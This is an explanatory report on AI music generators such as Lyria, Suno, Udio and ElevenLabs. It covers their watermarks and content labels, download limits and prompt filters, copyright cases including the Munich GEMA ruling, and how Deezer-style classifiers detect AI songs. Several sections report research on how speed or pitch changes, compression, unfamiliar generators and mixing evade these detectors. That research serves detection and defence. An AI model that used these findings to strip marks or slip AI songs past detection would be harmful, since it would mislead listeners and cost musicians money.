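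The evidence for the voiceprint claim is indirect so far. The musicians' lawyers point to the privacy notice for ProducerAI, a song-making service that Google bought shortly after launching Lyria 3. In the notice, Google says that using the service "may involve the extraction of a biometric voiceprint from a vocal recording". That could refer to voices that users upload, which would prove little about Lyria's training. Google calls the claim speculative and says that Magenta RealTime, an openly available model with the same architecture as Lyria, contains no trace of voiceprints.

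Better-known artists are now bringing voice claims against Suno. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that Isbell and other musicians accuse it of exploiting their identifying attributes. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights have separately sued it for hundreds of millions of dollars over the artists' voices, images and likenesses. Suno will find it harder to argue that nobody would recognise the voices of artists this famous.

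RouteNote's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tools to protect creators and artists* reports that YouTube, which Google owns, publicly supports the NO FAKES Act, a proposed US law against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. Such a law would give a singer a claim over a copied voice without having to prove that the song copied a melody or a recording. It would not help with the umbrella song if that song took only Swift's style.

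## How rival music generators mark and restrict their songs

Google's safeguards cover only songs made with Google's models, and many AI songs come from other companies. More than 100 million people have used Suno and over two million pay for it, according to company figures reported in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Udio also turns written prompts into full songs. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, now generates music too, and Stability AI, better known for images, makes the music generator Stable Audio.

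Google watermarks the audio and lets users download the song. Suno labels the file, has promised a watermark, and limits how many songs each user can download. Udio has stopped downloads altogether.

### Suno's label and its promised watermark

In August 2026 Suno began attaching Content Credentials to songs as users download them. These credentials are the same kind of signed metadata that Google Cloud uses, and they identify a song as AI-generated and made with Suno. Anyone can check for them on a public Suno web page by uploading a file of up to 100 MB or pasting a link. The check can find Suno's credentials, find none, or be inconclusive.

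The credentials follow an open standard, so other software can read them too. The Gemini app might recognise a Suno download as AI-made even though the song has no Google watermark, if Suno's credentials meet Gemini's technical requirements.

Suno also lets developers run the check automatically and for free, within a rate limit, whereas Google bans bulk checking in SynthID Detector. The difference makes sense because unlimited checks would help someone remove a watermark, but nobody needs a detector to delete metadata.

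Suno's label relies on metadata, which is easily lost, so the company is too optimistic when it tells users that "the label travels with the file wherever it's shared". Songs downloaded before the change have no credentials. Suno adds them when a user downloads a song, so anyone who plays a song on its website and records the computer's sound output gets a copy without them.

A watermark would survive that kind of recording much better. On 6 August, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, wrote in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (2026) that Suno would adopt new watermarking and fingerprinting technology "in the coming weeks". He wrote that it would resist tampering without affecting the sound, but did not name it. Engadget's *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable* compared the plan to SynthID but noted that it wasn't clear how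 Suno's version would work.

Four months later, Suno does not seem to have announced that it is using the watermark, though it may have started doing so quietly. The public can't check for the watermark because Suno's detector page detects only Content Credentials.

Fingerprinting could be more useful than the watermark. If Suno keeps fingerprints of the songs its users have made, a match would show that a song came from Suno. This would work after the metadata was gone, and it could cover songs made years ago, as long as Suno still has them. Suno hasn't said it plans to use fingerprints this way, though it would fit the stated purpose of helping distribution companies fight fraud.

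Distributors, which deliver musicians' songs to streaming services, have money at stake. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal, download caps, watermarks* explains that since April 2024, Spotify has charged labels and distributors €10 a month for each track on which it detects flagrant artificial streaming. The distributor TuneCore passes the fee on to the account holder. A distributor that could read Suno's watermark would know which songs came from Suno before accepting them.

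Suno was not alone in being late. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies that make or host AI content, including Google, Suno and ElevenLabs. Seven did not appear to have one. Only one company had a detector that recognised all the images its own AI had made. The published summary gives no such result for audio.

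### Artist names, uploads and matching

When a prompt names an artist, Suno and Udio both replace the name with a description of musical characteristics. Shulman presents Suno's rule as stricter than other companies', writing that Suno has never allowed prompts for specific artists or copyrighted songs. In practice, the results may not differ much from those of the Gemini app, which treats an artist's name as broad inspiration. A user who types a singer's name into any of the three probably gets a song in roughly that singer's genre, sung in a different voice.

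Suno also left artists' names out of the information it paired with its training music, as the musicians suing Google say Google did with Lyria. A detailed description of a singer could still produce a similar voice.

Uploads are a bigger concern for Suno than for the Gemini app's song maker, which works from words, photos and videos. Suno also accepts audio, so a user could upload a hit and ask for a new version of it. Suno screens uploaded audio and lyrics with help from outside companies. In June its chief product officer, Jack Brody, named Audible Magic, ACRCloud and Musixmatch as partners in this screening, according to Wieduwilt, a journalist who covers AI music tools.

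Checking an upload is easier than checking a finished AI song, because an audio fingerprint can directly match the original recording of a hit. Suno checks prompts and finished songs with Sentinel, a system from the lyrics company Musixmatch that compares them with existing compositions and lyrics. Musixmatch said on 6 August that Suno was its first customer.

Sentinel is the closest known equivalent to the filter Google announced for Lyria 3. Suno has disclosed a little more about its filter than Google has, namely who supplies it and that it covers compositions. Neither company has published how many copies its filter catches or how many songs it blocks by mistake. Koutsikos and colleagues' results with AI re-creations are a reason not to assume that either filter catches most copies.

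Suno's agreements with record companies are starting to make its rule about artists depend on the artist's consent. Warner Music settled its lawsuit against Suno in November 2025 with a deal that, according to Engadget, lets Suno license the music and likenesses of Warner's artists. BMG signed a deal in August 2026 that covers artists and songwriters who choose to take part. Believe, which distributes music for independent artists, followed in September. Brody told Axios that Suno still blocks direct requests for a known artist or song, but that its next products will be built around artists who opt in and get paid. The singer Ali Gatie already lets fans remix his songs on Suno by changing the lyrics and production style.

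So the same request could be forbidden for one singer and a paid feature for another. That seems fairer to artists than banning or allowing such requests for everyone, as long as artists have a real choice. Users will have fewer rights in the resulting songs. Brody says in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* that some of the ownership rights will differ because these songs are "no longer original music creation".

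In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that the labels had licensed union members' recordings to AI music generators without paying or crediting the musicians. According to the union, Universal licensed recordings to Udio, and Warner licensed them to both Udio and Suno. Both labels dispute that their contract with the union requires payment for this use.

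### How record deals changed downloads

The Warner settlement also outlined limits on downloads. According to Music Business Worldwide, Warner's announcement said that users would need a paid account to download songs and that paid accounts would have monthly caps. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) explains the slightly softer limits that the company introduced on 3 September 2026.

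| Suno plan | Downloads | Commercial use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | Up to 7 in total | No |
| Pro | 20 a month | Yes |
| Premier | 60 a month | Yes |
| Premier, using Suno Studio | No limit | Yes |

Suno's free allowance may already be smaller for new users. *Suno Download Limits*, a guide from the rival generator Mubert that cites Suno's help centre in October, reports that the seven downloads apply to accounts opened before 3 September and that newer free accounts get only occasional downloads.

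According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, downloading a song again or downloading its separate instrument tracks doesn't use another download. Unused downloads expire at the end of the month, and subscribers can buy extra ones. The limits also apply to songs made before September. Paying subscribers must use a download on a song before they can release or sell it, so Music Business Worldwide describes the cap as a toll on getting Suno's output onto a streaming service.

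The cap mainly affects streaming fraudsters, who need large catalogues, since few other people need 60 finished songs a month. Collecting 10,000 songs within the Premier allowance would take 167 monthly subscriptions, which is possible but costs money and creates a pattern of accounts that Suno could notice.

The exception for Suno Studio, the company's editing software, leaves an obvious gap, because Premier subscribers can export as much as they like from it. Suno reasonably wants to protect professional musicians who move many small pieces of audio between programs, but it has not explained how it will stop fraudsters from exporting songs the same way. People can also record songs from shared links without downloading them, which would be tedious by hand but less so with software.

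Udio went further and disabled downloads after settling with Universal Music in October 2025. Under this arrangement, which Universal calls a "walled garden", users can make songs inside the service but can't take them elsewhere. This probably keeps AI songs off streaming services better than any label or watermark, because it doesn't depend on somebody checking the file later. It is also much harder on users, since even a songwriter with honest intentions can't take a generated chorus into a studio and finish it with a band.

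Licences have influenced distributors' decisions as well. In April 2026 Believe and TuneCore began automatically blocking songs from unlicensed generators, including Suno, while licensed tools such as ElevenLabs and Udio kept their access (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Believe, TuneCore, and Spotify crack down on unlicensed AI music in 2026*). Less than five months later, Believe became one of Suno's partners. Suno's songs were still AI-generated, so Believe seems to have objected to unlicensed training rather than to AI music as such. A distributor with that policy would need to know which generator made a song, and preferably which version, so a label reading only "made with AI" would not be enough.

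### ElevenLabs uses SynthID, but Google can't read its marks

ElevenLabs began using SynthID in June 2026, starting with text-to-speech audio generated on its free plan. It planned to extend the watermark to all its audio products, including music, "throughout July 2026", according to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*. Nothing made with ElevenLabs before June has the watermark.

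It is unclear whether ElevenLabs' songs carry the watermark yet. In August the company still described extending it to music as a future step, and it does not seem to have announced since then that this is done. Its documentation from late November describes watermarks in "ElevenLabs-generated audio" without listing products. Given the plan, music is probably included by now, but anyone who needs to know can check by making a song and running it through ElevenLabs' Audio Detector, as the company suggests. ElevenLabs generally doesn't watermark the output of other companies' models that it offers through its website.

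ElevenLabs tested SynthID before adopting it. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, reports a high detection rate, a low false positive rate and no audible loss of quality, but gives no numbers, so readers can't tell how high or low the rates are. Fletcher also writes that the mark survives trimming, compression and changes of speed, that each file gets its own pattern, and that nobody can copy the mark onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate. These claims are useful because they come from outside Google, but ElevenLabs is a partner announcing a new feature, so it isn't neutral.

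ElevenLabs is a little more specific than Google about how the mark stays inaudible. Its *Audio detector* describes patterns hidden at frequencies that existing sound masks. If this refers to SynthID, it supports the guess that Google means masking when it mentions "audio properties". ElevenLabs does not name SynthID there, and it removed the name from a later copy of its notice about the rollout. The removal may be only a change of wording, since ElevenLabs has not announced a switch to another watermark.

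The Audio Detector is free but requires an ElevenLabs account. It looks for the watermark first. If it finds none, it runs an older classifier that estimates from the sound whether ElevenLabs generated the speech. A positive result can come from either method, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the file contains a watermark.

ElevenLabs reports that its classifier has 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified files. This means that 99% of the files it flagged came from ElevenLabs, and that it found 80% of the ElevenLabs files in the test. The precision depends on the share of test files that came from ElevenLabs, which the company doesn't state. If that share was half, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the other files. At that error rate, only about two-thirds of its flags would be correct in a set where 2% of the files came from ElevenLabs. These figures are for a speech classifier,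 so they may not apply to songs.

Google's tools still appear unable to read ElevenLabs' watermarks, as ElevenLabs warned in August. In late November, ElevenLabs stated in its documentation that no other platform could detect them. It also says its own detector can't read SynthID marks from Google, Nvidia or OpenAI.

Companies that use the same watermarking technology can't detect each other's marks if each has its own secret key. Suppose ElevenLabs and Google both used the textbook watermark with different keys. A marked song that scores 5 on average with the right key would average 0 with the other company's key, because the mark would cancel out just as the music does. A Google detector would therefore treat the ElevenLabs song as unmarked.

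A detector can hold several keys and try each in turn, with a modest loss of accuracy. If each test wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked songs, four tests together wrongly flag about 0.4%. Raising the threshold from 3.09 to about 3.48 would bring the total back to 0.1%, but the detector would then catch about 94% of marked songs instead of 97%. SynthID may work differently, perhaps with one pattern for everyone and a payload that identifies the company. In that case, the separate detectors would reflect a decision about which results to show.

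Google's Detector already reads the marks of several partners, so the obstacle to sharing is probably not mainly technical. Companies may have good reasons to be careful, because the secret part of a watermark could leak and every additional public detector gives attackers another place to test altered files, with limits that the watermark's owner doesn't control. OpenAI has kept its own checker separate too.

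To check an unfamiliar song, a listener would have to upload it separately to detectors from Google, ElevenLabs and Suno. Even if all three came back negative, Udio or a model running on someone's own computer could still have made it.

### The Munich ruling against Suno

On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA, the German society that licenses music for more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers. GEMA had sued Suno in January 2025 over six songs, among them "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin". The case concerned the songs' tunes and words, not the original recordings.

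Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains that much of the background was undisputed. Suno had ripped the songs from YouTube, bypassing a technical lock, and trained on them. It stored each recording with details such as the title, genre and lyrics. GEMA then prompted versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model with a song's title, its lyrics and a musical style. It repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times and documented the outputs that most resembled the originals.

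Suno argued that its model held mathematical patterns rather than copies, and that GEMA had caused the resemblance with narrow prompts. The court rejected both arguments. The prompts specified no melody, harmony or rhythm, yet the outputs matched the originals at such length and in such detail that the court ruled out coincidence and concluded that the model had memorised the songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that, under the court's test, a work doesn't have to exist as a separate file, so long as it is fixed in the model in a form that technical means can make perceptible. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared this to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work imperfectly.

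Suno's complaint about the prompts is partly justified. Lyrics influence a tune because they fix the number of syllables and suggest where the stresses fall. Repeating a prompt also makes rare results more likely to appear. If only one output in 100 were a recognisable copy, 176 attempts would have about an 83% chance of producing at least one, while 4 attempts would have about a 4% chance. GEMA's evidence therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get a copy by accident. GEMA didn't need to show that, because neither the syllables nor the repetition supplies the notes of "Daddy Cool", so the model must have learned them from somewhere. Morrison Foerster expects the finding about prompts to be a focus of any appeal.

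The court held Suno, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the copies because Suno had chosen the training music and designed the model. It also held that offering the model to the public was an infringement. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this exception can cover preparing music for analysis, but not keeping whole works in the finished model. Suno could not have relied on the exception anyway, because it had bypassed YouTube's lock.

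The court applied US law to the training, which took place in the United States, and also rejected Suno's fair use defence there. It gave weight to the model's production of songs substantially similar to the originals, which distinguished the case from recent US decisions in favour of AI companies. Suno must stop using the six songs without permission, disclose how extensively it used them and pay damages, which the court has not yet calculated.

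Other judges may disagree about memorisation. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the English High Court found that Stability's image model had not memorised the works and was not an infringing copy. The case involved a different model and different evidence, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear it on 10 November 2026.

The Munich judgment was not final when the court issued it, and CMS, a law firm that tracks AI cases, describes it as not yet final. In August Suno said it was considering its options, including an appeal, but nobody seems to have reported whether it has appealed.

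A watermark would not have changed the outcome. It identifies the generator that made a file, which GEMA already knew because it had generated the files itself. An inaudible signal in a copy of "Forever Young" also doesn't change the tune. Two of the infringements the court found, storing the songs in the model and offering the model to the public, happen before there is any output to mark.

Suno's rule about artists' names wouldn't have stopped GEMA's prompts either, because they used titles and lyrics, the same kinds of details that Suno had stored with the training music. This evidence is hard to reconcile with Shulman's statement that Suno has never allowed prompts for copyrighted songs, though perhaps the rule existed and the software failed to enforce it. A filter that recognised the lyrics would have blocked these prompts, and Google says it has one for developers who use Lyria 3.5.

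Even a perfect filter would leave the memorised song inside the model. A company has to change the training to remove it, or get permission for the music it uses. Suno has partly done both. In September it released a new generation, v6, and announced that it would retire its earlier models. Brody told Axios that Suno had built v6 from scratch with licensed Warner music and Suno user data, and had also used technical and preference lessons from the earlier models. He did not say what the user data consists of. If it includes songs that people made with the old models, some of what those models memorised could end up in v6.

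### The companies compared

In the table, "undisclosed" means that the company has not published the answer. "Not researched" marks an open question, not a company's silence.

| Company | Audio watermark | Public check | Artist named in a prompt | Matching against known works | Can songs leave? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | SynthID in every Lyria track | Gemini app and SynthID Detector | App: broad inspiration. Developers: requests for a specific voice blocked | Lyria 3 outputs compared with existing content; method undisclosed. Lyria 3.5: undisclosed | Yes |
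| Suno | Promised in August 2026; launch and design undisclosed | Content Credentials only, on new downloads | Name replaced with a description | Uploads, lyrics, prompts and outputs; error rates undisclosed | Yes, with limits since September 2026 |
| Udio | Not researched | Not researched | Name replaced with style tags in a 2025 study | Not researched | No, since its settlement with Universal |
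| ElevenLabs | SynthID since June 2026; music planned for July, completion undisclosed | Audio Detector, for its own marks only | Not researched | Not researched | Yes; launched for commercial use, according to Tom's Guide |
| Stability AI | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

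## How streaming services find and label AI songs without a watermark

Suppose the person who made the sock song releases it under an invented band name to earn money. Musicians can't upload songs directly to Deezer, Spotify or Apple Music, as Value the Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* explains, so a distributor has to deliver it. The song arrives with Google's watermark unless editing has destroyed it, but the watermark helps the streaming service only if the service's software checks for it.

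Deezer, a French streaming service, uses its own classifier. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an October announcement on Deezer's news site, lists Suno, Udio and Riffusion among the generators Deezer can detect. The description of the detector doesn't mention Lyria or SynthID. It is unclear whether Spotify, Apple Music or YouTube checks uploaded music for SynthID. This would be easiest for YouTube, since Google owns it. The others would need an arrangement with Google, because the public SynthID Detector doesn't allow bulk checking.

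### How many AI songs arrive, and how many people hear them

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all deliveries. A year earlier, Deezer (2025) reported over 50,000 a day, or 34% of deliveries. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that the share first passed half in July 2026.

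Fully AI-generated tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, so most may have come from bots. At that rate, real people playing AI songs would account for less than 0.5% of all streams.

AI songs still reach many people's playlists. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists had none.

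The 57% figure depends heavily on the classifier's false positive rate, because a single flagged track is enough to count a subscriber. If a new subscriber brings 1,000 songs, all by human musicians, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of human songs has a 63% chance of flagging at least one. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is about 10%. Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a page for business customers, puts the rate below 0.01%. If that is right, most of the 57% do have AI songs.

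### The traces a generator leaves in the sound

Most people can't pick out AI songs by ear. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of participants failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant judging all three correctly, about 12% would have passed by guessing, so the listeners did worse than chance, presumably because the AI songs sounded human.

Software can identify AI songs by traces that listeners don't notice. These traces come from the decoder that turns a generator's numerical code into sound. The code has far fewer values per second than the finished audio, so the decoder stretches it in several stages. Deezer's paper *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) shows that a common way of stretching the code leaves regular peaks in the frequency spectrum.

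Each stage, called a deconvolution, inserts zeros between the values and then smooths the result with a short learned filter. In a stage that doubles the number of values, inserting the zeros turns 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The new sequence equals a constant ½ plus a wave that alternates between +½ and −½. The original sequence had no wave, so inserting the zeros added a tone.

More generally, suppose a stage receives *f* values per second and multiplies their number by *k*. Inserting the zeros copies the spectrum to every multiple of *f*. The strongest part of the spectrum is usually the constant part, at 0 hertz, so the copies create peaks at:

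0, *f*, 2*f*, 3*f*, … up to *kf*/2

A stage that multiplies the number of values by 8 therefore creates five peaks. The filter that follows typically covers only three to seven values, too few to remove all the peaks. Later stages copy the remaining peaks along with the rest of the signal. The neural codec EnCodec has four stages, which multiply the number of values by 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. As a result, its 48,000-hertz version has 161 peaks, one every 150 hertz.

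The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music it was trained on. The researchers trained the Descript Audio Codec four times, using three music collections and different random starting points, and the peaks appeared in the same places every time. Training on better recordings therefore can't remove them.

Deezer's published detector starts by averaging a song's spectrum over time. The melody keeps changing, so it blurs into a smooth slope, while the peaks stay where they are. The software subtracts the slope and normally keeps only the range from 5 to 16 kilohertz, where there is less melody. It then combines the heights *x* of what remains at each frequency into a single score:

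chance of AI = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Frequencies where a generator leaves peaks tend to get positive weights. The model has about 10,000 weights, compared with 20 million in a competing neural network. The model correctly recognised 99.97% of human songs and every song from the versions of Suno and Udio it was trained on.

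If a classifier is trained on human songs that are mostly classical and AI songs that are mostly pop, it may learn to recognise the genre instead of AI music. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, avoided this by passing 25,000 human recordings through several decoders and training a neural network to tell the originals from the copies. Each copy had the same music as its original, so the network could only identify it by the traces the decoder left. The network was right 99.8% of the time. It also recognised 99.9% of excerpts from 50 songs that MusicGen had made from text prompts, although it had not been trained on any such songs.

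Deezer (2026) reports the same 99.8% accuracy for its working detector. The detector probably combines several methods, since Deezer has applied for patents on two.

### Whether classifiers recognise Lyria

The best available test uses Lyria RealTime, a different Google model that produces music continuously as the user changes the instructions. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on human music and on songs from ten generators, including Lyria RealTime. They trained nine of the detectors themselves, first with Lyria RealTime songs in the training data and then without them. They also checked how many of 8,672 human tracks, uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, the detectors wrongly flagged as AI.

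| Detector | Lyria RealTime missed, seen in training | Lyria RealTime missed, not seen in training | Old human tracks wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deezer's published method | 15.6% | 97.3% | 5.6% |
| AST | 0.0% | 7.4% | 20.2% |
| ViT | 0.3% | 30.5% | 59.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2% | 40.1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |

Deezer's published method found most Lyria RealTime songs after training on similar songs, but almost none without that training. ResNet18+Spec missed no AI songs, but it also flagged seven out of ten old human songs (last column), so a streaming service couldn't use it. It probably learned to recognise the particular human recordings in the benchmark and treated most other music as AI-made, which would explain both results.

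Liu and colleagues also tested two commercial detectors as sold. Ircam Amplify missed 79.2% of the Lyria RealTime songs and Resemble AI missed 43.6%.

The only evidence on detecting Lyria 3 itself is anecdotal. In *What AI-Music Detectors Actually Detect*, Bordovský trained a classifier on about 13,500 tracks, including songs from twelve generators but not Lyria. It rated a Lyria 3 track "100% human". A second classifier, built on a large pretrained music model, rated it 79.4% human. One track isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but the result matches what happened with Lyria RealTime when the detectors hadn't been trained on it.

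Google's decoders are hard for outsiders to study. Afchar and colleagues wanted to study SoundStream, which many of Google's models use, but Google had not released a trained version. A streaming service can collect Lyria songs instead, since anyone can make them in the Gemini app. Deezer says it can add detection for almost any generator if it has suitable examples, and that it has made progress on detecting generators it has no examples from. Deezer may therefore already detect Lyria 3 without having listed it.

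### Edits and mixtures that classifiers miss

**Changing a song's speed or pitch** moves the peaks away from where the detector looks for them, as it does with a watermark. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Deezer's published method missed 93.6% of AI songs after a pitch shift of one or two semitones and a 10% tempo change. The neural network AST missed only 4.2%, so not every classifier has this weakness.

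*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), a paper with two Deezer co-authors, fixed the problem for speed changes. Its detector puts the frequencies on a logarithmic scale, where a change of speed moves every peak by the same distance. It then slides the expected pattern of peaks along this scale and keeps the best match. The position of the match also shows how much the speed changed.

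The next table shows the share of Suno v5 songs that each design detected, calculated from the published F1 and precision scores. The speed changes ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original speed.

| Training songs | Test songs | Older Deezer design | New design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | Unedited | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Unedited | Speed changed | 0.4% | 58% |
| Speed changed | Speed changed | 60% | 98% |
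| Speed changed | Pitch shifted | Not given | 16% |

Pitch shifting is harder because the software changes the pitch without changing the song's length, which weakens the peaks as well as moving them. But the new detector gave a randomly chosen pitch-shifted AI song a higher score than a randomly chosen human song about 96% of the time. Most of the misses therefore came from a threshold that was too high for these songs. A lower threshold would catch more of them but might also flag more human songs.

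Compression can hide the traces too. After Afchar and colleagues re-encoded the audio as AAC at 64 kilobits per second, a fairly low quality, their network recognised fewer than 1% of the copies from EnCodec's highest setting, but still recognised 99.7% of the human originals. When it found no familiar trace, it classified the music as human. Further training on edited songs restored most of its accuracy, but the researchers warn that training will always leave out some edit or generator.

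Classifiers can miss songs from **unfamiliar generators**, even when they were trained on other versions from the same company. Deezer's published method recognised every song from a version of Udio it had trained on, but only 39.83% from another version. Bordovský's classifier had been trained on Suno's versions up to 3.5 and version 5.5, yet it rated a song from version 4 as 76.8% human. A classifier can therefore miss songs from a new release until somebody collects examples and retrains it.

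**Songs that mix human and AI work** contain fewer traces, or traces in only some places. Liu and colleagues used a version of MusicGen to rework human recordings according to musicians' suggestions. Deezer's published method missed 36.8% of the reworked recordings, and AST missed 4.8%. These were complete AI remixes, so the numbers may not apply to a human singer over a Lyria backing track. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) and *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) cover songs like that, where some of the instrument or voice tracks are AI-made.

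**Music under speech** matters more to broadcasters and YouTube than to a music service. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a neural network on clean songs, simulated television and 40 hours of real television. One version was trained on clean music and the other mostly on music mixed with speech. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

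| Test audio | Trained on clean music | Trained mostly with speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean songs | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Simulated television | 0.342 | 0.661 |
| Real television | 0.186 | 0.472 |

Half of the real television audio contained AI music, so a program that flagged every clip would have scored about 0.67, better than either network. The recordings were unusually poor, at 8,000 values per second, because they came from an archive that monitors thousands of channels. The test also used AI songs that five detectors, including the network trained on clean music, had already recognised in clean form, so the scores might have been even lower with songs that were harder to recognise.

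### What a wrong flag costs a musician

Deezer automatically removes songs flagged as AI-generated from its algorithmic recommendations, keeps them out of its editors' playlists and labels their albums. By the end of 2026, it plans to add a switch that hides AI-generated tracks, albums and related artists from a user's search results. If Deezer wrongly flags a human band's songs, the band could lose most of its chances of finding new listeners, and fans might think it had lied about playing its own music.

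A flag alone doesn't stop royalties. Deezer withholds payment for streams it considers manipulated, whoever made the song. But a flag can still reduce a band's earnings if it makes the band harder to find.

Deezer's claimed false positive rate is low enough to make such cases rare. On a day with 90,000 AI tracks and as many human ones, a rate of 0.01% would mean nine wrongly flagged human tracks, or about 3,300 over a year of such days. Nearly every flag would be right, because AI songs are so common among new deliveries. Liu and colleagues measured a rate of 5.6% for the published method, which would mean about 5,000 wrongly flagged human tracks a day. Their test used old recordings and a detector they had trained themselves, so it doesn't contradict Deezer's figure, but it shows how much the rate depends on the music.

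Some musicians are more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Bordovský passed one human recording through EnCodec, and his main classifier then rated it 97.7% likely to be AI-made because it had detected EnCodec's decoder. A singer-songwriter who cleans up an old demo with an AI tool could be flagged for the same reason, even though she wrote and performed every note.

Dugelay and colleagues call the possible harm to human musicians "irreparable" and recommend that a person review a flag before a service acts on it. A simple detector makes the review easier, because the reviewer can see which peaks raised the score. With a large neural network, the musician usually has nothing specific to dispute. A service could not review all 90,000 flags a day, but it could review the ones that musicians appeal.

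### Labels that depend on the uploader

Asking uploaders whether they used AI avoids wrongly flagging honest musicians. In September 2025 Spotify announced support for AI credits in a format developed through DDEX, an organisation that sets standards for the data accompanying songs. Labels and distributors can use the format to state whether AI contributed to the vocals, instruments or post-production. Spotify said the credits were not meant to punish artists or lower a song's ranking.

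These credits suit partly AI-generated songs better than a single label for the whole track. A band that used Lyria only for a 20-second introduction could declare AI instruments and leave the vocals unmarked. Many listeners seem to want this detail. In Wendel's November survey, 80% of people agreed that services should label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music.

But if the sock song's maker doesn't disclose the use of AI, its credits look the same as those of a song made without it. People running streaming fraud have every reason not to disclose it, so voluntary credits will mostly identify honest users and leave the tracks that cost other musicians money unlabelled.

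Under rules it introduced in March 2024, YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic content that they altered or generated with AI, and its guidance gives AI-generated music as an example. YouTube adds the disclosure itself for soundtracks from Dream Track. If a creator doesn't disclose AI use, YouTube can label the video, and it can penalise people who repeatedly fail to disclose. Music Business Worldwide has since reported that YouTube would detect and label AI videos automatically. That could help when creators don't disclose, but a detector that examines only the pictures would miss an AI soundtrack on a human-made video.

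Deezer doesn't rely on what uploaders say about their songs. In June it launched a free website that checks playlists from 20 platforms for AI songs. Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry* quotes Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, as saying that "no other company has followed our lead yet". Deezer sells its detector, so it benefits if other services think they are behind.

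### Watermark and classifier compared

| | SynthID watermark | AI-music classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Songs it can find | Those from companies that add a mark the checker can read | Those from generators similar to the ones in its training |
| What a positive result shows | Which company's AI made or edited the audio | That the song is probably AI-made, and sometimes which generator is likely |
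| New generators | Works from the first day if the company adds the mark | Often needs examples and retraining |
| Songs made before the tool existed | Can't find them | Can find them |
| False alarms on human songs | Google has published no rate | Below 0.01% according to Deezer; 5.6% to 71.6% for the detectors in the earlier table on old recordings |
| Who can check large catalogues | Google and anyone it permits | Anyone who trains or licenses a classifier |

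A watermark has the greatest advantage over outside classifiers when a generator is new. Lyria 3's songs carried a watermark from the day Google launched it, when no outside classifier could have trained on them. Afchar and colleagues suggested that if companies watermarked their generators' songs, this could stop most casual users from spreading unlabelled AI songs, though they acknowledged that the technique is "far from flawless".

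A watermark checker and a classifier together could find more AI songs than either could alone, as the earlier example of 1,000 uploaded songs shows. Lyria made 20 of the songs, other generators made 380 and people made 600. The watermark checker found 19 of the Lyria songs. Suppose the service also has a classifier that was never trained on Lyria, and that it catches 95% of the other AI songs but only 5% of the Lyria songs, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the human ones. These percentages are also invented.

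| Method | AI songs missed | Human songs wrongly flagged | AI share of the unflagged songs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark only | About 381 | 0.6 | 39% |
| Classifier only | 38 | 3 | 6% |
| Both | About 20 | 3.6 | 3% |

Adding the watermark check nearly halves the number of AI songs missed, although Lyria made only 20 of the 400 AI songs. The check adds less than one wrong flag per 1,000 songs. If the classifier had trained on Lyria and also caught 95% of its songs, it would miss only 20 AI songs by itself, and the watermark check would catch one of those. The watermark would still show which flagged songs came from Google.

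## What the law requires of marking and detection

Streaming services can mostly decide for themselves whether to look for AI music, but Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act now require the companies that generate it to mark it. Only regulators and courts can decide whether Google complies, and they may see evidence that Google hasn't published. This section provisionally compares Google's public statements with the texts of the laws.

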